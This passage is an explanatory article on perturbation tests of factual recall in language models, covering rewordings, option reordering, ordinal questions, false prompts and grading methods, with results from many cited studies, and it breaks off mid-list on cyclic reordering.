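# Perturbation tests of factual recall in language models

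## What a perturbation test of factual recall is

In a perturbation test of factual recall, a researcher asks a language model a question, makes one controlled change to the prompt, asks again, and measures how the answer changes. Factual recall means giving a correct answer from what the model learned in training, without documents or search. The researcher asks twice because one right answer is weak evidence of recall. A model may answer "Warsaw" because it learned that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. It may also be right by luck, because it tends to pick the first option in a list or names the Polish city that appeared most often in its training text.

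The question "What is the capital of Poland?" can go through all the main kinds of change:

| Change | New prompt | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Which city is Poland's capital?" | Warsaw |
| Answer format | The question with four options, Warsaw at A | A |
| Index | The same options in a new order, Warsaw at C | C |
| False statement | "The capital of Poland is London", then the question | Warsaw or London, depending on the instructions |
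| Few-shot examples | Solved questions that give Madrid for France and Oslo for Italy, then the question | Warsaw, if the prompt asks for true answers |
| Different subject | "What is the capital of Hungary?" | Budapest |

Because the prompt contains a false statement, the tester has to decide whether to tell the model to give the true capital. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) made 62,992 prompts like the London one by pairing every country on their list with every other country's capital. They ran these on Pythia and GPT-2, two families of small open models. They point out that the task is ambiguous, because the model could reasonably give either the answer it knows or the one it has just read. Telling the model to give the true capital removes the ambiguity. Without that instruction, the test measures which of the two answers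 the model tends to give, so "London" is not a mistake.

False solved examples raise the same difficulty, since a model might treat them as a request for wrong capitals. In *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024), the open model LLaMA-65B answered 52.45% of questions correctly after ten true examples, but only 29.45% after ten with false answers of the right type.

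### Where the answer comes from

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of these steps:

p(w₁, …, w_N) = ∏ₜ p(wₜ | wₜ₋₁, …, w₁)

Each factor comes from softmax(W·hₜ + b), where hₜ is a vector the network computes from the preceding text, and W and b are numbers it learned in training. Softmax turns the scores W·hₜ + b into positive values that add up to one. To produce an answer, the model picks a token at each step, either the most probable one (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities.

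Some testers grade the text a model writes, and others compare the probabilities of the candidate answers directly, because the answer can change when the probabilities barely move and stay the same when they move a lot. When Petroni and colleagues gave BERT-large, a 2018 model that fills in blanks, the sentence "The official language of Mauritius is", it assigned English a log-probability of −0.6 and French −0.9, or roughly 55% and 41%. A rewording that moved eight points of probability from English to French would cause a flip, a change in the model's answer, although very little has happened inside the model. Conversely, "Warsaw" could drop from 95% to 50% and still be the top answer.

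The bare question does not contain the word "Warsaw", so whatever raises that word's probability must be in the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and then leaves fixed. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) uses the usual term, parametric knowledge, for what the parameters encode during training, as opposed to what a system fetches from an outside source when it answers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes the main findings on how models store this knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated, using synthetic facts, that a model can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. Geva and colleagues described a transformer's feed-forward layers as key-value memories, in which a pattern in the incoming text acts as the key and the matching value raises the probability of certain tokens.

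A perturbation test measures only a model's outputs, from which we infer what its parameters supply. But Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that a model can encode a fact, meaning that it correctly completes a passage like its training text, yet fail to recall the fact when asked.

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Poland, capital, Warsaw). This notation shows which part of the fact a perturbation changes. Rewording the prompt changes how it expresses the relation but leaves the triple the same. Replacing Poland with Hungary changes the subject, so the object must change to Budapest. Asking for Poland's official language changes the relation. A reverse question gives the object and leaves out the subject, as in "Which country has Warsaw as its capital?" Some facts don't fit neatly into a triple.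 Calderon and colleagues take facts from Wikipedia prose, such as that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and treat each one as a proposition that links two entities in the order the text mentions them.

### Fixing the expected answer

The expected answer is the answer a model should give after the change, and the tester chooses it before running the test. The idea draws heavily on software testing. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted it to language systems with a method called CheckList, which separates invariance tests, where the output should stay the same, from directional expectation tests, where it should change in a specified way.

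Their examples show that the same kind of edit can serve different tests, because the right output depends on what the system is asked to do. Replacing one place name with another in a tweet to an airline should not change whether a system rates the tweet as positive or negative, but Google's commercial system changed its rating in 20.8% of such cases. When "England" is replaced with "Turkey" in one of two matching questions about England's population, however, a system that detects duplicate questions must now reject the pair.

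Some perturbations make a question unanswerable, so the model should refuse or point out the flaw. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) defines seven families of changes to school arithmetic problems. Six keep the answer the same, and the seventh makes the problem unanswerable. A factual counterpart of the seventh would be "In what year did London become the capital of Poland?"

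*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) offers a workable criterion for changes that should not affect the answer: the correct answer stays the same, and the prompt still contains everything needed to reach it. Testers often use another language model to check this, which is risky. In *perturber*, a software library of ready-made text changes, Tran (2026) shows a rewrite that turns "What is the capital of France" into a question beginning "Why did the capital of France". The judge, Llama-3.3-70B, accepted the rewrite as having the same meaning. "Paris" is hardly an answer to a "why" question, so a tester who trusted the judge would have recorded a bad prompt as a failure of recall.

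### Two models with the same score

Suppose one model recalls capitals and another uses a shortcut, a cue that often leads to the right answer without knowledge of the fact. The second model names the country's largest city. When asked for the capital of Poland, both answer "Warsaw", so we can't tell them apart from their answers to that question.

Changing the country from Poland to Hungary doesn't distinguish a model that recalls capitals from one that names the largest city, because Budapest is both. Changing it to Turkey does, because the first model answers "Ankara" and the second "Istanbul". The Hungary question can still detect a simpler shortcut, such as repeating "Warsaw" from a solved example earlier in the prompt. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) describes another shortcut, selection bias, in which models favour certain option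 labels whatever the options contain. A model that strongly favours A will seem to know the answer when Warsaw is option A, but not when Warsaw moves to C. A change can only reveal a shortcut that would then give a different answer from recall, so the tester needs to choose each change with a particular shortcut in mind.

Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT-large might have learned which names occur together without "understanding" the sentences that state the fact. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) looks for such cases by adding noise to the numerical representation of the subject. If the model depends on the subject to find the answer, the answer's probability should fall. Where it barely falls, the paper treats recall as less likely. For some prompts the probability rose, possibly because the rest of the wording revealed the answer.

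Failure after a change is also ambiguous. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the London experiment on 31 open models. When a false capital in the prompt was followed by the standard question, Qwen3-14B favoured the true capital in 0.0% of cases. When the prompt ended instead with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" (or the relevant country), the figure was 95.0%. A researcher who used only the standard question might have concluded that the model did not know the capitals.

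### The LAMA probe

Perturbation tests of recall grew out of a broader question: could a language model serve as a knowledge base, a database that stores facts as triples and returns them on request? Petroni and colleagues raised this question in the title of their 2019 paper. Their LAMA probe (for "language model analysis") turned each triple into a sentence with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ___". They considered a model to know a fact if it could fill the blank correctly. They allowed only single-token answers and ranked the right one against a shared vocabulary of about 21,000 tokens.

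BERT-large ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time across 41 relations from Wikidata, and 74.5% of the time for one-to-one relations like "capital of". These results are for models from 2018 and 2019 and are now of interest for the method.

LAMA used one handwritten template per relation. Other templates did better or worse for some relations, so the LAMA paper called its scores a lower bound on what the models knew. The paper also tested the effect of varying the wording. For up to 100 facts per relation, it took ten Wikipedia sentences that stated the fact, blanked out the object in each and recorded how the rank of the right word changed. The rank varied least for the two BERT models and one version of ELMo, a slightly older model. All three had trained on Wikipedia and may have seen those same sentences, which makes it harder to attribute their consistency to anything beyond memorised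 text.

Seven years later, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) returned to the question in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* and answered mostly no. They tested the open model OLMo-3-7B at 105 points in its training, asking for facts such as (France, capital-of, Paris) in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If all formats drew on one store of knowledge, a fact the model could retrieve in one format should also have been retrievable in any other format it had already mastered. In 47.9% of the cases they could test, the model could not retrieve the fact in the other format by the expected point.

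Larger models are also still sensitive to wording. Romanou and colleagues' tests included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, two commercial models that have since been superseded. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, which test reasoning as well as facts, the worst word-level change, such as a typo or a split word, lowered their scores by an average of 6.5 and 9.3 percentage points respectively, though GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. New tests are needed to show whether the newest models are steadier on plain factual questions.

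### What the names mean

There is no standard list of perturbation types. Tran lists 68 changes in 11 families, Romanou and colleagues use four categories, and Golsefid uses seven families. These lists overlap only partly, and none covers the whole Poland table. The first two, for instance, set out to collect changes that preserve meaning, which excludes switching to Hungary. Tran also complains that each study writes its own version of the same change, with small differences that make results hard to compare, so it helps to check the actual prompts before relying on a label.

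"Index" is the most ambiguous term. In multiple-choice work, it suggests an option's letter or number. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) studies how models locate facts in a list by order of mention, which is an index in the sense of position. Golsefid uses "index" as a verb for numbering the levels of a perturbation from L1 to L5. For recall, an index change alters the number, letter or position used in a prompt to identify an item, such as changing "first" to "second" or option A to option C. A change in severity level is not an index change in this sense.

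"Counterfactual" is nearly as loose. A counterfactual change can put something untrue in the prompt or swap one element of the fact for another, so the term covers both London and Hungary. *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* also applies the word to solved examples with false answers. It is more useful to group these with other changes to few-shot examples (the solved question-and-answer pairs that come before the real question), because their effect may depend as much on how a model uses examples as on the falsehood.

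### The order of work

1. Choose facts, and first ask for each one plainly. Fouilhé and colleagues found that Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled none of their book authors even without a false statement in the prompt. Such a model has no memory for the false statement to override.
2. Make one change at a time, and keep the rest of the prompt identical.
3. Write down the expected answer for every changed prompt before running the model, including "refuse" where that is right.
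4. Grade the answers by a fixed rule. Exact match requires the output to equal the reference answer; substring match requires only that the output contain it. Record results fact by fact, since a change can break some answers while repairing others. Tran reports a word-swap that left average accuracy almost unmoved while around fifty answers changed on each model.
5. Compare the shift with a control. Any edit moves some answers, so the usual choice is a paraphrase control, a rewording that keeps the meaning. *Compared to What?* (2026) subtracts the paraphrase's effect from that of the change under study and tests whether the remainder is larger than chance would produce.
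6. Interpret what is left by asking which shortcuts would have produced the same pattern of answers, and run another change for any that would.

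## Choosing the facts and rewording the questions

Rewording is the easiest perturbation to describe. The hard parts are choosing facts that have a settled answer and making sure the reworded question still has the same answer.

### Choosing the facts

A test fact needs exactly one right answer. If the prompt is "Name a city in Poland", a model that answers "Warsaw" to one wording and "Kraków" to the next has made no mistake. For this reason, *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023), which reuses a set of reworded prompts called ParaRel, measures consistency only on relations that give each subject a single correct object. Where Wikidata listed several objects for a subject, Heinzerling and Inui (2020), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases: On Entity Representations, Storage Capacity, and Paraphrased Queries*, kept one arbitrarily and discarded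 the rest. This worked because they then trained a model on exactly those facts. If a model is already trained, its training data may have included all the objects, and a tester who had discarded some would mark true answers as wrong.

The question also has to specify how detailed the answer should be. "Honolulu", "Hawaii" and "the United States" are all true answers to "Where was Barack Obama born?", while "In which US state was Barack Obama born?" has only one.

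Answers should differ from fact to fact. Heinzerling and Inui chose birthplaces for their rewording experiment partly because birthplaces vary widely. If they had asked what kind of thing each subject was, a model could have done well by answering "human" whenever the subject looked like a person's name, and it would also have appeared fully consistent when the questions were reworded.

Some answers change over time. Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed it back in 2022, so a model's training data may include texts that give either name as current. If the model answers one wording of the question with "Astana" and another with "Nur-Sultan", the tester learns little about recall. Testers can avoid this problem by asking about facts that don't change, such as birthplaces. For facts that do change, adding a date to the question usually solves it.

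The subjects should range from famous to obscure, with results for the two groups reported separately. When Heinzerling and Inui trained a model to memorise millions of statements, most of its errors involved rare entities, with a median of three appearances in the data, and most of its correct answers involved entities that appeared more than 100 times. A test made up of capital cities therefore shows recall at its strongest, while one made up of minor footballers may leave almost no correct answers to perturb.

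Finally, a test should include some invented subjects. A model cannot recall the birthplace of a person who never existed, so any success on such questions comes from guessing or from a shortcut, like matching a Swedish-sounding name to Sweden. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, used random strings as subjects and the digits 0 to 9 as answers, so a model with no information should be wrong 90% of the time. On strings it had never seen, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was wrong in 88.9% to 90.2% of cases. With realistic names, the baseline isn't known in advance, but a tester can measure it by giving invented people names typical of one country and counting how often the model names that country.

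The prompt should make clear whether the model may decline to answer. If it may, the expected answer for an invented subject is a refusal, and models are not very good at this. On Golsefid's unanswerable arithmetic problems, four models, the strongest of them o4-mini, recognised a made-up entity in only 33% to 67% of cases, though they recognised missing information in 92% to 95%. Tran's library excludes edits that change a question's content, such as replacing its subject with an invented one, from its rewording tests.

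### Asking the plain question first

The tester first asks each question plainly and keeps only the ones the model gets right, because the test measures whether rewording makes a model fail on facts it can otherwise recall. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hallucination-R1*. Of 9,910 questions in a dataset called SimpleQuestions, the small open model Qwen2.5-3B answered 2,106 correctly and GPT-5 answered 5,437. The researchers then reworded each correctly answered question five times. At least one rewording produced a wrong answer for 86.7% of Qwen2.5-3B's questions and 26.0% of GPT-5's.

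Dividing the same failures by all 9,910 questions would have given figures of about 18% and 14%. The two models would then have looked almost equally steady, because the small one had so few right answers that could turn wrong.

However, the filter keeps some lucky guesses, which tend to fail under any rewording. The "plain" question is also only one possible wording and may not be the best one, so the filter drops any question that the model got wrong at first but would have got right in other words. There can be many of these. In a separate experiment, Yu, Wu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write up to eight rewordings of each SimpleQuestions item and then answer them. It answered 24.5% of the individual rewordings correctly. It got at least one wording right for 40.8% of the original questions, and every wording right for only 10.8%.

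A cautious tester can ask each plain question in two or three ordinary wordings and keep only the facts the model gets right in all of them, then separately record which failed questions the model answers correctly after a rewording. Repeating the identical prompt also helps, because some models answer partly at random. Yu, Wu and colleagues turned random sampling off. Golsefid could not, because o4-mini has no such setting, and instead asked every unchanged problem three times.

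### Making a rewording

The simplest method is a handwritten template. A tester rewrites "What is the capital of X?" as "X has its seat of government in the capital city of ___" and applies it to every country. Checking the template once covers hundreds of questions, but an awkward template spoils all of them.

The other common method is to have a language model rewrite each question. Tran's library separates several kinds of rewrite. One changes the vocabulary and keeps the grammar, another does the reverse, and others change the register (such as to legal or childlike language) or translate the text into another language and back. Applying them separately lets the tester see which kind of change affected the answer. A free rewrite changes vocabulary, grammar and register all at once, and Tran warns that it may also raise accuracy, since the new question can be clearer than the old one.

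Models that reword questions can fail by changing the meaning or by barely changing the wording. Qwen2.5-3B kept the meaning in only 64.7% of its rewrites of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Qwen3-8B kept the meaning in 98.7%, largely because it produced near-copies. A high rate of preserved meaning is therefore weak evidence of good rewriting unless the tester also measures how much the wording changed.

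### Checking that the question is still the same

Heinzerling and Inui trained a model on sentences of the form "S was born in O" and then queried it with "S is from O". This rewording is doubtful because the two sentences express slightly different relations. Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, but his family moved to Munich when he was a baby, and a biographer might reasonably say he was from Munich. This fault is subtler, and so easier to miss, than the rewrite in Tran's library that turned a "what" question about France into a "why" question.

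Four checks catch most faults of this kind.

**Entailment.** One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Golsefid had a language model label each rewritten problem as entailing the original, contradicting it or neither, and used a second model-based check on the meaning. Together with the other checks, these accepted 4,473 of 5,673 candidates. Golsefid required only that the new text entail the old, but requiring entailment in both directions is safer for recall questions. "Warsaw, on the Vistula, is the capital of Poland" entails "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", so a question built on the longer sentence would pass a one-way check even though the river gives the model an extra clue.

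Yu, Wu and colleagues had at least three graduate students judge each of 500 pairs of questions, and took the majority view. The students were to accept a pair only if the rewording did not change the entities, relations, conditions or expected answer. They accepted 83.0% of single rewordings, and the main model judge, DeepSeek-V3, accepted 87.5%. These rates are close, but two judges can accept the same share of pairs and disagree about which ones, so a tester should report agreement pair by pair.

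The tester uses a reference source to check that the reworded question still has only one answer. "Which Polish city has a royal castle?" fails this check because "Warsaw" and "Kraków" are both correct. Reversed questions often fail it too, and Wang and colleagues left out every reversed query that had more than one answer.

Tran pairs the judge's verdict with edit distance, which counts how many characters changed. This catches near-copies that any judge would approve. Similarity scores from a neural network are less useful because they largely track the judge's verdicts (a rank correlation of 0.57, against −0.37 for edit distance). Tran also gave the judge edits that were meant to change the content. It called only 15% of them equivalent, compared with 67% of the legitimate edits. This is an easy way to check whether a judge approves everything, although Tran's trial used only six texts.

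### What happens to the answers

In 2020, Heinzerling and Inui asked what a model has learned when it can complete a sentence it was trained on. It might have memorised the string, linked two names so that "Barack Obama" prompts "Hawaii" whatever the question, or stored the fact in a form it can retrieve when the wording changes.

They trained RoBERTa-base, a fill-in-the-blank model from 2019, on 100,000 sentences of the form "S was born in O". To rule out a mere link between names, they added 100,000 sentences of the form "S died in O" with different places, so the model had to attend to the verb. It learned 98% of the full set. Then they changed the wording of the birthplace queries:

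| Change to the query | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| An added ellipsis | 95% |
| "S, who is from O" | 35% |
| A question instead of a statement | 32% |
| "S is from O" | 20% |
| Forms with brackets or a distracting clause | 3–13% |

Accuracy fell as the new wording moved further from the old one in the model's internal representation (a correlation of −0.68), but the model still held the facts. After further training on at most 500 examples of a new wording, it reached 90% accuracy on that wording. Those examples cannot have taught it the other 99,500 birthplaces, so they taught it how the new wording related to facts it had already encoded. A copy of RoBERTa without any earlier training on ordinary text did far worse, staying between 1% and 4% on the least similar wordings even after 500 examples. The ability to recall a fact through different wordings therefore seems to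 come largely from that earlier training.

**ParaRel, 2021.** Heinzerling and Inui had put the facts in themselves. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested facts that models had picked up in ordinary training. They wrote ParaRel, a set of 328 fill-in-the-blank templates covering 38 relations, and measured how often a model gave the same answer to two templates for the same fact. With n templates there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so

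consistency = (pairs with matching answers) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Suppose a model correctly answers "Warsaw" to four wordings of a question but answers "Kraków" to a fifth. Its accuracy is 80%, but only six of the ten pairs of answers match, so its consistency is 60%. Every model tested had poor consistency, and consistency varied widely between relations.

The measure ignores whether answers are correct, so a model that always outputs "London" scores 100%. *UniArk* (2024) therefore adds a version that counts only correct answers, and another that compares the answer to each rewording only with the answer to the original prompt. The score also depends on which answers the model is allowed to give. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* restricts models to the answers listed for each relation, which makes agreement easier than in free text.

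The templates in ParaRel reword only the relation, while *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) changes only the subject's name. Its dataset, RedirectQA, takes alternative names from Wikipedia redirects, the entries that send a reader who types "Burma" to the article on Myanmar. Across 13 models, whether the answer was right often depended on which name the question used.

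A tester who uses only the standard name will miss failures that occur with other names. Wikipedia redirects can supply those names, but they need checking because some are misspellings or closely related topics. A misspelling tests tolerance of noise, and a question about a related topic may have a different answer.

**Rewordings built to cause errors, 2026.** Yu, Wu and colleagues went looking for the wordings that do the most damage. They trained a small model to rewrite questions and rewarded it when the rewrite kept the meaning, differed from its other attempts and led a question-answering model into error. These are the results on SimpleQuestions for four of the eight models they tested:

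| Model | Right at first | Of these, wrong after one rewording | Wrong after at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 21.3% | 40.1% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.1% | 34.8% | 71.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.4% | 39.8% | 51.4% |
| GPT-5 | 54.9% | 9.9% | 26.0% |

The figures in the last column are high partly because five rewordings will catch more errors than one, even if nothing else changes. If each rewording failed independently with probability p, the share of questions with at least one failure would be 1 − (1 − p)⁵. For DeepSeek-V3 that gives 92%, far above the actual 51%, so its errors must cluster on certain questions that fail repeatedly. For Qwen2.5-3B the formula also gives 92%, close to the actual 87%, so nearly every correct answer could fail under rewording.

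The rewordings are also unlike everyday ones, since the rewriter's instructions suggested double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language. Models not specially trained for rewriting caused similar failure rates when given the same instructions. With DeepSeek-V3 as the rewriter, Qwen2.5-7B failed on 50.8% of the TruthfulQA questions it had first answered correctly, compared with 45.5% for the specially trained rewriter.

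Bad rewordings may explain some of the failures. On TruthfulQA, GPT-5 answered incorrectly after 6.2% of single rewordings, and the human annotators had accepted about 4.5 percentage points fewer rewordings than the model judge did. A few bad questions that the judge wrongly accepted could account for much of GPT-5's figure, though not for the 40% or 50% seen in smaller models. The wrong answers can also suggest why a model failed. One question with the answer "Greek" drew "English" after one rewording and "film" after another. "English" could be a failure of recall, but "film" isn't a language, which suggests that the model misread the question.

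GPT-5 was the newest model in that study, and none of the rewording studies described here tested a model released in the second half of 2026.

In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added a single word to the end of each otherwise unchanged question. The word was polite (such as "please"), random (such as "banana") or an insult. They ran 900 questions on seven models and limited each answer to one token. Random words lowered accuracy in all seven models. GPT-5-nano fell from 64.7% to 60.3%, and Gemini-2.5-Flash fell from 59.1% to 45.9%. Polite words did not reliably improve accuracy, and in four of the models accuracy fell steadily as the insults grew stronger.

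Most of Gemini's 13-point drop came from arithmetic rather than lost facts. Arithmetic problems made up a third of the questions, and Gemini's accuracy on them fell from 82.0% to 53.0% after a random word. On elementary science questions, the closest of the three sets to factual recall, its accuracy went from 36.2% to 34.0%, a change small enough to be chance.

The one-token limit also matters. When Shimgekar and colleagues let the models answer freely, adding a random word lowered Gemini's accuracy only from 79.4% to 77.7%, and GPT-5-nano's drop was no longer statistically significant. The word's position mattered too. Strong insults lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy by 4.2% at the end of the question but only 0.2% at the beginning. A stray word seems to do most of its harm when it comes just before the answer and the model can't work the answer out first.

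### Why reworded questions fail first

Testers rarely know how often an ordinary fact appeared in a model's training data, or in what words. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by adding made-up facts. They paired random strings with digits, put each pair into two training sentences, and trained small add-on modules called LoRA adapters while keeping the rest of the model fixed. Then they asked for the digits directly, in a paraphrase, and with the relation expressed differently. The table shows the error rates of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B as the number of facts grew, compared with a 90% error rate for random guessing.

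| Inserted facts | Direct | Paraphrased | Relation rephrased | Strings never seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 3.5% | 15.2% | 19.4% | 88.9% |
| 2,048 | 5.2% | 19.6% | 23.8% | 90.1% |
| 8,192 | 33.4% | 57.1% | 62.6% | 89.7% |
| 28,672 | 84.6% | 87.8% | 89.1% | 90.2% |

Wang and colleagues explain the rising errors by limited storage. Choosing one of ten digits takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. If a memory of B bits has to hold M such facts and B/M falls below 3.32, some answers must come out wrong however cleverly the memory is organised. The lowest possible error rate D then satisfies

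log₂ 10 − h(D) − D log₂ 9 = B/M

where h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D). A memory of 160 bits can hold about 48 facts perfectly. If it has to spread itself evenly over 500, at least 65% of the answers will be wrong. On this view a crowded model keeps a blurred version of each fact, which may be enough for the familiar question and not for an unfamiliar one.

The evidence for the storage part is good. With 8,192 facts, Qwen3-8B got 70.4% of direct questions wrong with the smallest adapter and 10.5% with the largest.

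The link to wording is weaker. The formula covers how many facts fit in memory, not how the questions are worded. At 512 facts, direct recall was nearly perfect, so the model almost certainly had enough space, yet paraphrases already added almost 12 percentage points of error. That gap looks more like Heinzerling and Inui's result, in which the model had tied the fact to the sentence it was learned from. Crowding then seems to make things worse, since the gap grows to 24 points at 8,192 facts before both error rates approach guessing. Wang and colleagues report results on the reworded questions for only one adapter size. Testing larger adapters would help separate the two causes. If the extra room closed the gap at 8,192 facts but not the one at 512, both causes would be at work.

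With ordinary facts too, a model may fail a reworded question even though it has encoded the fact. It may have tied the fact to certain words, or stored it too weakly to recall it when the wording changes.

### Changing the language

Translation is the most extreme rewording because it keeps the fact the same while changing nearly every word and often the alphabet. An early study, *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022), tested two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, with paraphrased fill-in-the-blank prompts. The models were about as consistent in English as a model trained only on English, but considerably less consistent in other languages.

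In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) wrote roughly 800 questions whose answers were countries, such as which country Mumbai is in, and put them to 14 models in 13 languages. Several models correctly named Saudi Arabia as Rashed Al Shashai's country when asked in Arabic, but not when asked in English, Hindi or Swahili. Models were generally more accurate when the question was in the language associated with the right country. Llama-3-70B was wrong 2.4% of the time in that language and 9.9% of the time in others, while the smaller Llama-3-8B was wrong 4.6% and 25.8% of the time.

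Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that models store many facts separately by language, but their design leaves room for a shortcut. When the question is in Arabic and the answer is Saudi Arabia, a model can be right by naming a country where people speak Arabic. A model that always did this would make no errors on questions whose language matches the country and many on the rest, which is the same pattern they attribute to separate storage. Asking about invented people would help to settle whether models use this shortcut. If a model also places invented people in Saudi Arabia when the question is in Arabic, part of the advantage on matching questions comes from guessing.

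Their score for transfer between languages requires the same caution as ParaRel's consistency. The transfer score is 2(1/(d + 1) − 1/2), where d is the difference between the two error rates, so a model that is equally wrong in every language gets the maximum of 1. To offset this, they combine it with a separate accuracy score.

Translation also changes the subject's name, and RedirectQA shows that a new name alone can make a model fail to recall the answer. A tester can separate the two effects by asking the English question twice, once with the name in Latin letters and once in Arabic script. If the model answers "Saudi Arabia" again when the name is in Arabic script, the obstacle was probably the name and not the language of the question, provided that invented names in Arabic script don't produce the same answer.

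## Changing the number, letter or position that picks out an answer

Changing the index in a question (the number, letter or position that picks out the answer) usually changes the expected answer, whereas rewording the question does not. A model that ignores the index will repeat its original answer.

### Ordinals in the question

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, asked GPT-3 models of different sizes for the first and the second president of the United States. Mid-sized models answered "George Washington" both times. They linked Washington to the presidency, but the number in the question did not change their answer. Asking only about the first president would not have revealed this, because the most famous answer is also the right one.

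Those models are long out of date, but the test works on any series with a settled order. It tells the tester more with four positions than with two, because different faults produce different wrong answers:

| First | Second | Third | Fourth | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Adams | Jefferson | Madison | All correct |
| Washington | Washington | Washington | Washington | The number has no effect |
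| Washington | Jefferson | Adams | Madison | The model knows the early presidents but not their order |
| Adams | Jefferson | Madison | Monroe | The model is off by one |

The model that mixes up Adams and Jefferson gets half of these answers right, and the one that always says "Washington" gets a quarter. Neither gets two neighbouring positions right, so scoring by correct pairs is stricter than scoring by correct answers.

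Chemical elements suit this test. Each atomic number belongs to one element, and reference tables print the number beside the name, so a model can recall that number 26 is iron without counting up from hydrogen. The question should mention the atomic number, because "the second element" could mean the second one discovered.

Questions about office-holders need more care because some can be answered in more than one way. Grover Cleveland was both the 22nd and the 24th US president, and Donald Trump both the 45th and the 47th. Asking who the 24th president was has one right answer, but asking which number president Cleveland was has two. "The first president of Poland" could mean Gabriel Narutowicz, who took office in 1922, or, more loosely, Lech Wałęsa, the first president voters elected directly.

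A model can answer some of these questions correctly by guessing a famous name instead of recalling who held the position. If it guesses Abraham Lincoln, it will be right about the 16th US president but wrong about the 17th, Andrew Johnson. Results should therefore cover the whole series, not just its famous members. As a paraphrase control, the tester can replace "second" with "2nd", which should not change the answer.

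If the model fails, the tester can ask the same thing without a number: "Who followed George Washington as president?" A model that now answers "John Adams" has encoded the order of the two men but has trouble using the number.

### Telling a letter from a place

In a multiple-choice test, the tester should count flips by the text of the chosen option, not its letter. Suppose a model answers A when Warsaw is at A. If Warsaw then moves to C, the model has flipped if it answers A again, but not if it answers C.

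Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, asked Phi-3-mini, a small open model, which type of energy a radiator gives off. It chose option A, "heat". They then reordered the options so that "electrical", "solar" and "light" each took a turn at A, and the model chose A every time. It still had some knowledge of the answer, because in the three orders it got wrong, "heat" received 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability shared among the four letters.

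This model might favour the letter A or the first place in the list. In the usual layout A is always first, so reordering the answer texts can't show which one it favours. The same problem arises in *PageRecall* (2026), which tests a system that answers questions from scientific papers. On 50 questions, the system chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D, the last option, 22 times.

To separate the two, the tester has to change one and hold the other still:

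| Options from top to bottom | What changes for Warsaw | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| A Warsaw, B Kraków, C Gdańsk, D Poznań | Starting layout | A |
| C Warsaw, D Kraków, A Gdańsk, B Poznań | Letter only | C |
| B Kraków, C Gdańsk, D Poznań, A Warsaw | Place only | A |
| A Gdańsk, B Poznań, C Warsaw, D Kraków | Both | C |

A preference for a letter or position shows most clearly on questions the model can't answer, such as the capital of an invented country. Suppose the model picks A in the starting layout. If the labels are then reordered but the texts stay in place, a model that favours the letter A will choose the third option, now labelled A, while a model that favours the first position will choose the first option, now labelled C. Out-of-order labels are unusual, which may itself lower accuracy. A tester can avoid this by putting the same dash before every option and asking for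 the full text of the answer, so that only position can have an effect.

Results conflict on whether an option's letter or its place matters more. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) showed models the options of legal questions without the questions, and found that place mattered more. An earlier study by Zhou and colleagues, which Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) describe in *ABCD*, found that accuracy fell further when emoji replaced the option letters than when the options changed places. This is weaker evidence of a preference for particular letters, because a model might handle emoji labels badly without favouring any letter. To tell whether letter or place is responsible, a tester has to change each separately on the model in question.

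### Four orders or twenty-four

Suppose a model can recall 60% of the answers and picks A for the rest. It scores 100% if the right answer is always at A, 60% if the right answer is never at A, and 70% in a balanced test, where a quarter of the right answers are at A (60% plus a quarter of the remaining 40%). The score with no right answers at A equals the share the model can recall, but a tester can only set up that test after finding out which letter the model defaults to.

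Cyclic reordering gets round this. The tester asks each question four times, moving every option down one place each time and the last one up to the top:

1. Warsaw, Kraków, Gdańsk, Poznań
2. Poznań, Warsaw, Kraków, Gdańsk
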